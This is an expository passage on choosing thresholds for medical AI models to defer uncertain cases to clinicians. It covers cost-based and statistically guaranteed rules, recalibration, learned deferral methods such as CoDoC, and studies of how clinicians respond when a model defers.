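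A threshold chosen to defer a set share of cases meets that target only on average. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day and defers an average of 20% will have about 10 to review on a typical day, but 15 or more on one day in 16.

With a performance target, the developer works the other way round, using labelled source cases to find the loosest threshold at which the accepted cases meet the target. For a target of at most 15% errors, this threshold is 0.12. The stricter thresholds of 0.06 and 0.09 miss the target, so it is worth checking the whole range before choosing a value. A target of 10% would lower the threshold to 0.04.

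*Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case* bases its target on how closely doctors agree with each other. The model in that study outlines throat tumours on scans, and the Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Earlier work put the average agreement between human observers at 0.61. The researchers fitted a line relating uncertainty to Dice score in cross-validation, set the threshold at the uncertainty corresponding to 0.61, and checked it on patients they had held back. This is a stricter use of a target than the one in the table, because an outline right at the threshold is meant to be about as good as a second doctor's, so the average accepted outline should be better.

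### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Youden's index comes from the evaluation of diagnostic tests. Here the uncertainty score is the test and a wrong answer is the disease. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that go to the expert, specificity is the share of right answers that the model keeps, and the index is their sum minus one. At a threshold of 0.04, all three wrong answers go to the expert and the model keeps four of its seven right answers, so the index is 1 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.57, the highest in the table.

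The second-best threshold, 0.12, is close behind at 0.52. Without case 5 in the sample, 0.12 would have been chosen, so a single patient can change the threshold by a factor of three.

The index also has a price for errors built into it. On these ten cases it equals

$$J = 1 - \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{3} - \frac{\text{right answers deferred}}{7},$$

so accepting one error counts as much as 7/3, or about 2.3, unnecessary reviews. For a model that is wrong on 2% of cases, the same formula makes one error worth 49 unnecessary reviews. Nobody has decided that errors are that bad. The figure follows from the model's accuracy, and it would change if the model improved.

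Xu and colleagues describe a related measure that counts every case equally. It is the share of cases in which the model is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. On the ten cases, thresholds of 0.12 and 0.21 both give the highest value, eight out of ten. The measure has the opposite problem when errors are rare, since a model that is wrong on 2% of cases can score 98% by deferring nothing.

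### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review

It seems better to state the price openly. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for doing so. If a wrong answer costs C_error and a review costs C_review, then a case should go to the expert when

$$\big(1-\max_y p(y\mid x)\big)\, C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error, c = C_review / C_error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version with c = 0.2, so an error costs as much as five reviews. The model answers "diseased" when the probability of disease is above 0.8 and "healthy" when it is below 0.2, and it defers the cases in between to the expert.

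Cases 6 to 10 in the example have probabilities between 0.22 and 0.74, so they go to the expert, and the model answers cases 1 to 5. An uncertainty threshold of 0.06 gives the same division. The total cost is ten units, although the table shows that a threshold of 0.04 would have cost only six. The difference comes from case 5, to which the model assigned a 12% chance of disease. If that probability is right, letting the model answer such cases costs less on average than deferring them, and the higher total here is due to chance.

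*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues, however, that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. People put the model's estimates into the formula instead, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains.

If the model's probabilities were exact, one could calculate its error rate without labels. Chow showed how to do this from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. For cases 1 to 5, the model's probabilities imply an error rate of 7%. The actual rate is 20%, but five cases are too few to tell whether the model is poorly calibrated or the gap is due to chance.

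Chow's analysis also explains why each additional error takes more reviews to catch as more cases are deferred. A case at the threshold has an error probability of exactly c, so at c = 0.2, five more reviews catch about one more error, while at c = 0.02 it takes fifty. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) makes the same point about the slope of Chow's curve, which is steep at first and then flattens.

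| Rule | What it needs | Input in the example | Threshold | Reviews | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | scores | experts can read 20% | 0.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Performance target | scores and labels | at most 15% errors | 0.12 | 3 | 1 |
| Youden's index | scores and labels | none | 0.04 | 6 | 0 |
| Cost | calibrated probabilities | an error costs five reviews | 0.06 | 5 | 1 |

The cost rule is the best of these in principle because it requires someone to state how bad an error is, but people avoid it for the same reason. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a target error rate instead because meaningful costs are hard to specify in many applications. The rules can also be combined. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the deferral rate below a cap. This is probably closer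 to what a hospital with a fixed number of radiologists needs.

### What a guarantee requires

One error in seven met the 15% target above, but it is very weak evidence that the model's true error rate is that low. A model that was wrong on 40% of its accepted cases would do at least this well about one time in six. To claim that the error rate is below some limit, one has to show that a model with a higher error rate would be unlikely to do as well by chance.

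Suppose the model answers n labelled cases and makes k errors. If its true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be the left-hand side of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\, b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv solve this equation for b and use it as an upper bound on the error rate. The bound is too low with probability at most δ, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

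With no errors at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For a limit of 2% and 95% confidence,

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.98} = 148.3,$$

so it takes 149 accepted cases without a single error to claim an error rate below 2%. If the model accepts 70% of cases, that means labelling about 213. One error raises the requirement to 236 accepted cases, and two errors raise it to 313. The test is also hard on good models: one with a true error rate of 1% would get through 149 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

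This calculation is valid only if the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the labels. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that passes makes it more likely that a threshold passes by chance. To account for this, Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search and divide δ equally among its steps. The search starts with a threshold in the middle of the sorted scores, moves to a looser one if the bound is below the target and to a stricter one if it isn't, and repeats. With m labelled cases, this takes about log₂ m steps. For 1,000 labelled cases there are ten steps, each with a δ of 0.005, and the number of accepted cases needed when none are errors rises from 149 to 263.

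The procedure leaves a margin between the requested error limit and the error rate on the labelled data. When Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for an error rate below 2% on CIFAR-10, with 99.9% confidence, the procedure set a threshold at which the classifier answered 84.8% of the images in the labelled half and got 1.60% of those wrong. On the other half, the error rate was 1.49%.

The bound holds even if the uncertainty score is poor, but the model then answers fewer cases or misses the target. The bound does require labelled cases that are new to the model, because a network is usually both correct and confident on its own training images. The cases also have to be independent of one another, so 149 images from 40 patients can't be treated as 149 independent cases.

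Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, shows how near-duplicate images can inflate a model's measured accuracy. In a public collection of 7,200 brain scans, a third of the images were near-duplicates of others. A random split put copies of the same image in both the training and test sets, and an early version of the model reached 98.9% accuracy. With all copies of an image on the same side of the split, accuracy was about 96%.

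Even when new cases come from the same distribution, as the guarantee assumes, the bound applies only to the average error rate across accepted cases. This matters a lot in screening. If 5% of accepted patients have the disease, 149 accepted cases include about seven diseased ones. Getting all seven right shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is no higher than 35%. The overall error rate can therefore be below 2% even if the model misses a third of the diseased patients among those it accepts.

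### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, another method with a guarantee, gives each case a set of possible answers. *AI-Assisted Nutrition Estimation and Exercise Support for Integrated Lifestyle Management* uses it in a system that sorts images into 40 classes for people with diabetes. After training, the researchers set aside 400 labelled images for calibration and another 420 for evaluation. For each calibration image, they computed one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a high value means the model was badly wrong. For the sets to contain the correct class 90% of the time, they needed the 361st smallest of the 400 values, q, because 401 × 0.9 rounds up to 361. The set for a new image contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

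If a case's prediction set contains exactly one class, that class is the answer. Otherwise, the case can go to an expert. With the ten invented cases used for calibration and a target coverage of 80%, q is the ninth smallest value, 0.61. The set for a new patient contains every class with a probability of at least 0.39, so patients with a probability of disease between 0.39 and 0.61 get both classes and go to the expert. With a target of 90%, q is the largest value, 0.88, which comes from case 5, and patients with a probability between 0.12 and 0.88 go to the expert.

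Like the binomial bound, the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. It also strictly requires the model's probabilities to be fixed before the calibration cases are used. In the nutrition study, the researchers used the same 400 calibration images to adjust those probabilities and then to compute q, though adjusting a single number on 400 images probably makes little difference.

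The conformal guarantee applies to all cases together, so the error rate among accepted cases can be higher. In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the correct class, not the share of cases the model answers. Suppose 1,000 patients get sets that are right 90% of the time, and the model answers only when a set contains one class. If 700 sets contain one class and 300 contain both "healthy" and "diseased", all 100 errors fall among the 700 patients whose cases the model answers, because a set with both classes always includes the correct one. The error rate among those 700 is about 14%. The binomial bound, or a conformal method built for the purpose, can limit the error rate among accepted cases.

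### Common mistakes in setting the number

Many studies choose the threshold on the same data that they use to report its performance. Sharma ranked 1,112 test scans by predictive entropy and deferred the most uncertain 5%, about 56 scans, to a hypothetical radiologist. Accuracy was about 96% on all the scans and 98% on those that remained. The ranking worked well, since the deferred scans included about half of the model's 40-odd errors. But Sharma set the threshold on those same test scans, as Band and colleagues did in their tests, and presents it as one point on a curve, not as a recommendation for use.

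The bias is worse when the threshold is chosen based on performance. In *MCU-Net*, Seedat (2020) used dropout to flag uncertain outlines of the blood vessels in retinal photographs. Seedat tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 patches cut from 20 test photographs, and proposed 0.6 because accuracy, recall and AUROC held steady up to that point and then declined. There were no other photographs left for testing whether 0.6 would work again. One remedy is nested cross-validation, which sets the threshold on an inner split of the data and tests it on an outer one. It also shows how much the threshold varies between splits, which Sadib and colleagues checked for their thyroid model.

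Seedat's threshold is also weak because it is a proportion of the maximum uncertainty. If the maximum comes from the whole dataset, one odd image can change the cutoff for every case. The highest uncertainty among the ten invented cases is 0.26, so a threshold of 0.6 gives a cutoff of 0.156, and three cases go to the expert. Adding one badly blurred photograph with an uncertainty of 0.52 doubles the cutoff to 0.312. Now only the blurred photograph goes to the expert, and the model answers all ten original cases, including the three it gets wrong. A clinic doesn't know the maximum in advance, so it would have to keep the one from the source data, which would make the cutoff a fixed number again.

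Mutual information can be so small that rounding hides the differences between patients. Suppose five members give probabilities of disease of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 for one patient, and 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 for another. Their mutual information is about 0.0008 and 0.0011. Both round to 0.001 at three decimals, so a reader who copies a threshold of "0.001" from a paper that rounds this way cannot know which of the two patients should go to the expert. Rounding in software can also easily change the fourth decimal, because mutual information is a small difference between two larger entropies, and the 16-bit numbers that many systems use to save memory are about 0.00006 apart near 0.1.

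The threshold also depends on the base of the logarithm used to compute entropy. Sharma uses base 2, which gives entropy in bits, and rightly points out that the base does not affect the ranking. But a threshold of 0.10 set with natural logarithms corresponds to 0.144 bits, so someone who applies 0.10 to scores in bits will defer too many cases.

### One threshold or one for each class

Different kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to an expert review, 20 to a missed disease and 4 to a false alarm. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the answer "healthy" has an expected loss of 20p and the answer "diseased" has an expected loss of 4(1 − p). The case should go to the expert when both expected losses are above 1, which happens when p is between 0.05 and 0.75.

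Of the ten invented cases, the model now keeps only cases 1, 2 and 4. Case 5, where the model missed the disease, now goes to the expert. Case 3 also goes to the expert with an uncertainty of 0.03, while the model keeps case 4, which has an uncertainty of 0.04. A single threshold on the uncertainty score could not defer case 3 and keep case 4. This rule can, because it defers "healthy" answers at a lower uncertainty than "diseased" ones.

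Separate thresholds may be better even when the costs are equal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a threshold for each class. This makes sense if a model is overconfident about one class but not another.

*Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each HER2 grade in breast cancer tissue. HER2 is a protein that some tumours produce in excess, and pathologists grade it as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The researchers ran the model on each image 256 times with dropout and divided its confidence by the standard deviation across the runs, so a low ratio means an unstable answer. They used validation data to choose a minimum ratio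 for each grade, aiming to catch more than 30% of the errors while losing as few correct answers as possible. The minimums were 12.1 for 0, 16.2 for 1+, 11.6 for 2+ and 21.2 for 3+, so an answer of 3+ needed almost twice the ratio of an answer of 2+.

On 412 test samples from other patients, the thresholds caught 30.4% of the errors and rejected 7.2% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 80.8% on all samples to 84.9% on the accepted ones. The expert would receive 48 samples, 24 of which the model had answered correctly, and 55 of the model's 79 errors would remain among the accepted answers. The thresholds worked as Shen and colleagues intended on images from the same device and laboratory, but this doesn't establish whether catching about three in ten errors is enough. A looser set of thresholds caught 20.2% of the errors and rejected 3.6% of the correct answers.

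Separate thresholds require more data because each needs its own cases. Claiming an error rate below 2% for each of four grades would require 149 accepted cases in each grade, with no errors, or 596 in all, and more if all four claims have to hold at once. A hospital might need years to collect enough cases of a rare grade.

### What recalibration does to the ranking and the threshold

The usual way to recalibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a number T, the temperature, fitted on held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less extreme. With two classes, the method divides the log-odds by T. For example, an image with a top probability of 0.90 has an uncertainty of 0.10 if uncertainty is measured as one minus the top probability. Its odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 changes them to 3 to 1, which raises the uncertainty to 0.25.

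Recalibration changes every image's uncertainty in this way but keeps the images ranked in the same order. If the developer then resets the threshold using the capacity rule or a performance target, the same cases go to the expert. If the developer leaves the threshold at 0.10, the expert receives every image whose uncertainty was above 0.012 before recalibration. On the ten invented cases, the number of deferrals would rise from six to ten.

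Chow's rule, by contrast, sets its threshold from the costs, so the threshold doesn't change with temperature. With c = 0.2 and a temperature of 2, it defers eight of the ten cases instead of five. If the model was overconfident, deferring more cases is the right correction.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images the model is more confident about. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The model is more confident about the first. At a temperature of 2, the first image's top probability falls to 0.44 while the second's stays at 0.5, so the model is now more confident about the second. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It made the probabilities much better calibrated but left the trade-off between accuracy and coverage largely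 unchanged, while an ensemble of five networks improved both calibration and the trade-off. They advise against histogram binning, a recalibration method that gives every case within a range of scores the same value. A threshold can't separate tied cases, so which of them go to the expert is a matter of chance.

Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by mutual information, even with two classes, if the temperature applies to each member before averaging. Suppose two members give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 for one image, and 0.61 and 0.39 for another. The mutual information is 0.022 for the first image and 0.024 for the second, so the second would go to the expert first. At a temperature of 2, the values are 0.023 and 0.006, and the order reverses. Xu and colleagues fit two temperatures, for regions with different combinations of confidence and uncertainty, which can change the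 order even more.

This may help to explain a result that seems to contradict Rabanser and Papernot. In *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning*, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2023) compared several network designs, uncertainty methods and training set sizes on retinal photographs. They found a strong relationship between a model's calibration and how well deferral worked. Recalibrating after training also helped the uncertainty scores identify images that were hard to classify.

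More training data tends to improve both calibration and ranking, which could explain part of the relationship. It less easily explains why recalibration itself helps. For a single network with two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, so the benefit would have to come from scores that recalibration can reorder or from a threshold that stayed fixed. A developer who recalibrates a Bayesian model should therefore retest the ranking and reset the threshold.

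*How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* fitted the temperature on the APTOS photographs from India and applied it unchanged to another retinal dataset, MESSIDOR-2. Unless someone refits the temperature on local cases, deferral with a frozen threshold at a new hospital depends on two numbers from the source data, the temperature and the threshold itself.

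## What the expert adds, and deferral rules that are learned

Selective risk covers only the cases that the model answers. Experts make mistakes too, so the error rate across all patients also depends on how well they read the cases they receive:

$$\text{total error rate} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk} + \text{deferral rate} \times \text{expert's error rate on deferred cases}.$$

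Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A deferral rule sends 200 cases to an expert, including 60 that the model got wrong. The model answers the other 800 with 40 errors, so its selective risk is 5%, half its original error rate. If the expert errs on 15% of the deferred cases, that adds 30 errors, for a total of 70. If the expert errs on 30%, that adds 60, for a total of 100. The hospital has then paid for 200 expert readings without reducing total errors, although the selective risk is still 5%.

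Deferral reduces the model's errors only if the expert's error rate on the deferred cases is below the model's, here 60 in 200. Whether it also beats the expert working alone depends on how the expert would do on the other 800 cases. An expert who errs on 15% of the deferred cases and on 50 of the other 800 would make 80 errors alone. The combination would make 70, fewer than either the model or the expert. An expert with the same error rate on the deferred cases who errs on only 20 of the other 800 would make 50 errors alone. Deferral would raise that to 70, but the expert would read 80% fewer cases. A hospital short of readers may well want that trade, but it can't tell from the selective risk that it is making one.

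### Why deferred cases are harder than average

An uncertainty score tends to pick out blurred images, borderline disease and unusual anatomy, which are often hard for people as well. The expert who makes 80 errors when working alone is wrong on 8% of all cases but on 15% of the deferred ones. An analyst who applied the 8% rate to the deferred cases would expect 16 errors, but the expert makes 30.

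Human accuracy varies with the type of image. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. A typical annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses.

There is less direct evidence that doctors struggle with the same cases as models. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, found only a modest correlation between a model's uncertainty about chest X-ray reports and a proxy for human uncertainty. They had no labels from several doctors, so their proxy was disagreement between two rule-based programs that extract findings from reports, or an "uncertain" label from either program. Both are weak evidence of whether a radiologist would find the X-ray difficult.

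Some studies of readers also leave out the hardest images. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compared each of three readers with the other two on 6,904 images, excluding images on which those two disagreed. For age-related macular degeneration, this removed 423 to 803 images, depending on the reader. A deferral rule would probably send many such images to the expert, so accuracy on the remaining images may be a poor guide to accuracy on deferred cases.

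An expert may have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history or a different kind of scan. A mammogram that is ambiguous on its own may be easy to read next to last year's. The expert's error rate on deferred cases can therefore be much lower than you would expect from the image alone, so a hospital has to measure that rate.

### How clinicians respond when a model defers

Most estimates of combined performance come from simulation. Researchers take the answers that doctors gave without a model and insert them wherever the model defers. This assumes that doctors would give the same answers if they knew the model had deferred.

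*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients who were short of breath and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician treated three patients without a model and then six with one. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

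On the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But with deferral, clinicians failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment than they did with no model, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Every clinician in the deferral group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that disease was unlikely.

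Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real uncertainty score would miss some errors and withhold more correct predictions. The study is therefore evidence about clinicians' behaviour with a better deferral mechanism than a hospital is likely to have.

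Deferral also changes the mix of cases that the expert sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral rules to chest X-rays, using training images of which 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred about 10% of all test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training images, then at 48%, about 15% of the images the expert saw would show a collapsed lung, roughly five times the share in the full test set.

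Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 deferred photographs of galaxies each. Participants who saw mostly one class, whichever it was, were less accurate on that class than those who saw an even mix. One explanation is that people expect variety and begin to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice exams. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants weren't doctors. In screening, the change in class mix could even help doctors, since people tend to miss very rare targets and deferral makes disease less rare among the cases doctors see.

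In double reading, two readers assess every mammogram. Four radiologists in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reviewed first readings by either a commercial AI system or another radiologist. The odds that they would overturn a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, because its first readings were less accurate than the radiologists' (80.8% against 85.0%).

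In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an AI system replaced the second reader, and people made the final decision in disputed cases. Sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, within the study's margin. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. A person still read every mammogram in both of these studies, so they are evidence about reliance on a model, not about accuracy on cases a model has deferred.

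### Workload

The retinal triage study reports a large reduction in ophthalmologists' workload for each disease. They still had to read 7.3–8.0% of the images for diabetic retinopathy, 11.7–11.9% for retinal vein occlusion, and 13.5–16.8% for age-related macular degeneration. A clinic that checks for all three needs an ophthalmologist to read an image if any one of the checks is uncertain, so ophthalmologists could have to read from about 14% to 37% of images, depending on how much the uncertain images overlap across diseases. The share may also rise at a new site.

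*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* also found that the reading burden was much lower when an AI and one person read each photograph and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. This arrangement's accuracy was comparable to that of two human readers only in selected settings.

Counting images can overstate the saving in time. If a deferred image takes three times as long to read as an average one, deferring 20% of images saves 40% of the reading time, not 80%. Few studies measure how long deferred images take to read. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, is an exception. Two or three senior readers reviewed women whom the AI flagged for recall and the usual readers did not, and a member of the team timed these extra reviews with a stopwatch.

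### Learning to defer

An uncertainty threshold takes no account of the expert. It sends the same cases to a brilliant radiologist as to a mediocre one, including cases that the radiologist is more likely than the model to get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag show that, if every error is equally bad and a review is free, the best rule is to defer a case x when

$$\max_y P(y\mid x) \;\le\; P(\text{expert is right}\mid x).$$

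Suppose the model is 70% sure of its answer on one X-ray, and the expert would be right on 60% of X-rays like it. On a second X-ray, the model is 90% sure, and the expert would be right on 97% of X-rays like it. An uncertainty threshold would send the first X-ray to the expert before the second, but the best rule sends only the second, because only there does the expert's accuracy exceed the model's confidence. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferral carries the same penalty for every patient.

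Reviews also take time, so *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) adds an optional fixed penalty for deferral to the expert's errors. If the penalty is 0.05 of an error, deferring the second X-ray has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, which is still less than the model's expected error of 0.10. If the penalty is 0.10, the loss from deferring rises to 0.13, so the model should keep the X-ray.

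In practice, a network has to learn the rule from cases with both a true label y and an expert's answer m. Mozannar and Sontag add one output to an ordinary classifier, so that a two-class network has three: healthy, diseased and defer. Write s for the shares that the network gives to these outputs, which sum to one. Training minimises

$$-\log s_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

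If the expert was wrong about an image, only the left-hand term counts, and the network learns to give the correct answer itself. If the expert was right, giving more weight to deferring also lowers the loss. Suppose that, for some type of image, the probability of disease is 0.7 and the expert is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the outputs for "no disease", "disease" and "defer" are proportional to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives shares of 0.17, 0.39 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, as the best rule requires.

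One could instead train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. This also leads to the best rule if both models are good enough. Joint training helps when the network is small or has little data, because the network can neglect the cases the expert handles well and concentrate on the others. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, joint training gave a combined accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the separate models.

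The results with human labels are less one-sided. Joint training reached a combined accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the separate models and 95.2% for the simulated typical annotator working alone. But joint training deferred 48% of the images, while the separate models deferred only 21%. Joint training needed about 28 more reviews per 100 images to avoid 1.2 errors, and the comparison doesn't show which method is better at the same workload.

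For chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag did compare the methods at equal coverage, and joint training did better at every level. The expert was again simulated, and in one version it was always right when the X-ray showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. A network can easily learn that pattern, but a real radiologist's mistakes probably don't follow such a visible cue.

Combining a model with an expert can also make some kinds of error worse. Mozannar and Sontag tested how much more often inoffensive tweets were flagged as offensive if they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When the separate-models method chose between the two, the gap rose to 0.45, although the expert was equally accurate on both groups. A hospital should therefore check the combined error rate for each patient group as well as overall.

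### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic model, because the manufacturer or the regulator requires it to stay fixed. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that learns a deferral rule without changing the model. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in 2023.

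For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how scores are distributed among diseased and healthy patients, and how often clinicians are right at each score. It then defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better than the model, given a chosen balance between finding disease and avoiding false alarms. These scores usually form a band, and the model decides the cases above and below it.

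The method smooths its estimates, which matters when data are scarce. With only a few cancers, many bands fit the past cases equally well, and a plain search for the best band may pick one that does poorly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing beat a plain search when there were fewer than 1,000 tuning cases and made almost no difference with large datasets.

The table shows their breast-screening results at the settings that favour specificity, the share of healthy women the system correctly clears. Each pair of figures is sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

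| Setting | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferral to two readers and an arbitrator | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 | 2.1 before, 0.7 after |
| UK, deferral to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 | 1 before, 0.15 after |
| US, population new to the model | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 | 1 before, about half after |
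| US, another developer's model | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 | 1 before, 0.47 after |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Compared with double reading, CoDoC cut the reading by two thirds and reduced false alarms from about 990 to 790. This is a reduction of about 20%, though Dvijotham and colleagues give 25% in their summary. The result in the bottom row is less certain because its sensitivity of 96.7% means 29 of 30 cancers were found, and one more miss would lower it by more than three points.

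They also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of the systems but gave no improvement for the other two, which were much better than the radiologists. To find out why, they allowed CoDoC up to ten bands of scores and fit the bands directly to the test data. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on those two systems. If radiologists are no better than the model at any score, deferring to them based on the score can't improve the results. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before adopting deferral.

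The gains carried over to individual UK readers whose decisions hadn't been used for tuning. For the new US population, Dvijotham and colleagues refitted the deferral rule on local cases, so the result does not show that the rule would work there without refitting. All the clinicians' decisions came from existing records, and nobody had told them that a model had deferred. The study by Jabbour and colleagues is a reason to expect somewhat different decisions in practice.

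### Learned rules against uncertainty scores

A deferral rule learned from one set of images may fail on another. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, expected uncertainty scores to be more reliable on new images, because the scores don't depend on deferral patterns in the training data. They compared two learned rules with five uncertainty methods for detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

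The images came from AIROGS, a varied collection of 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which show glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and built every method on a ResNet-50. The one-stage learned rule used Mao and colleagues' loss function. For the two-stage rule, Wundram and Baumgartner trained an ensemble and then a small network that used the ensemble's predictions and entropies to choose between healthy, glaucoma and defer.

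The simplest uncertainty method measured how close a single network's probability was to 0.5. The others took the variance of ten predictions from an ensemble, dropout, a variational network or SWAG. SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights a network passes through during training. None of the methods used mutual information.

Wundram and Baumgartner varied the deferral rate by training each learned rule ten times with different costs and by moving the uncertainty thresholds in 200 steps. They judged each method on the images it did not defer, using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on glaucoma and on healthy eyes. Without deferral, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.85, but most methods found about half of the glaucoma cases or fewer.

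On ordinary test images, both learned rules helped at first, but one got worse beyond a deferral rate of about 15% and the other beyond about 40%. Small changes in cost caused large jumps in the deferral rate. As more images were deferred, accuracy on the accepted images rose steadily for SWAG, the variational network and the single network, but fell with dropout. However, dropout acted only after the network's final pooling layer, so the ten predictions shared nearly all of the computation. Most uncertainty scores were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold could suddenly defer every image. For the variational network, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

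The two-stage rule had learned a shortcut. It mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not its model would have classified them correctly. This was probably because the model missed 56% of the glaucoma cases but misjudged only 2% of the healthy eyes, so signs of glaucoma were a good clue that an answer might be wrong.

Whether this shortcut is harmful depends on the expert, whose decisions the balanced accuracy leaves out. Suppose the model alone would find 13 of 30 patients with glaucoma. The rule defers 20 of the 30, including those 13, and the expert recognises 18 of the 20. The model misses all ten patients it keeps, so its accuracy on accepted glaucoma cases is zero, but the number of patients found rises from 13 to 18. The extra healthy eyes that the expert has to read would count against this gain. Accuracy on accepted cases can therefore make a deferral rule look worse than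 it is, as well as better.

Wundram and Baumgartner claim that uncertainty methods avoid such shortcuts, because training gives the network no information about how its uncertainty will be used. But the class imbalance affects these methods too. In the chest X-ray test by Pesenti and colleagues, a plain confidence threshold deferred 48% of the diseased images, more than either rule trained on human answers.

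To simulate unfamiliar images, Wundram and Baumgartner added five levels of blur or random noise to the test photographs. Blur made little difference to most methods. With moderate noise, only SWAG and the variational network still improved as they deferred more. The two-stage rule got worse at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images it had right. With the one-stage rule, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes reduced the number of deferrals.

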